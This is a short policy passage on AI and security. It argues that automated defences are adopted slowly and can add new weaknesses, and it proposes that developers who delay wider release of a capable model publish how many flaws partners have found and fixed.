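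Adopting automated defences can be slow and can introduce new problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a widely used sepsis prediction tool that had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious about automated defences too, which delays their adoption. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks, so some are adding new weaknesses while trying to fix old ones.

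Delaying wider access to a model therefore works best when combined with efforts to build resilience. A developer that restricts a model could publish how many flaws its partners have found, how many they have fixed and how many users have installed the fixes. If repairs were going quickly, outsiders would have a reason to support a few more months of restriction. If repairs had stalled, waiting longer would achieve little, so the developer would need to help with them or give more defenders access.
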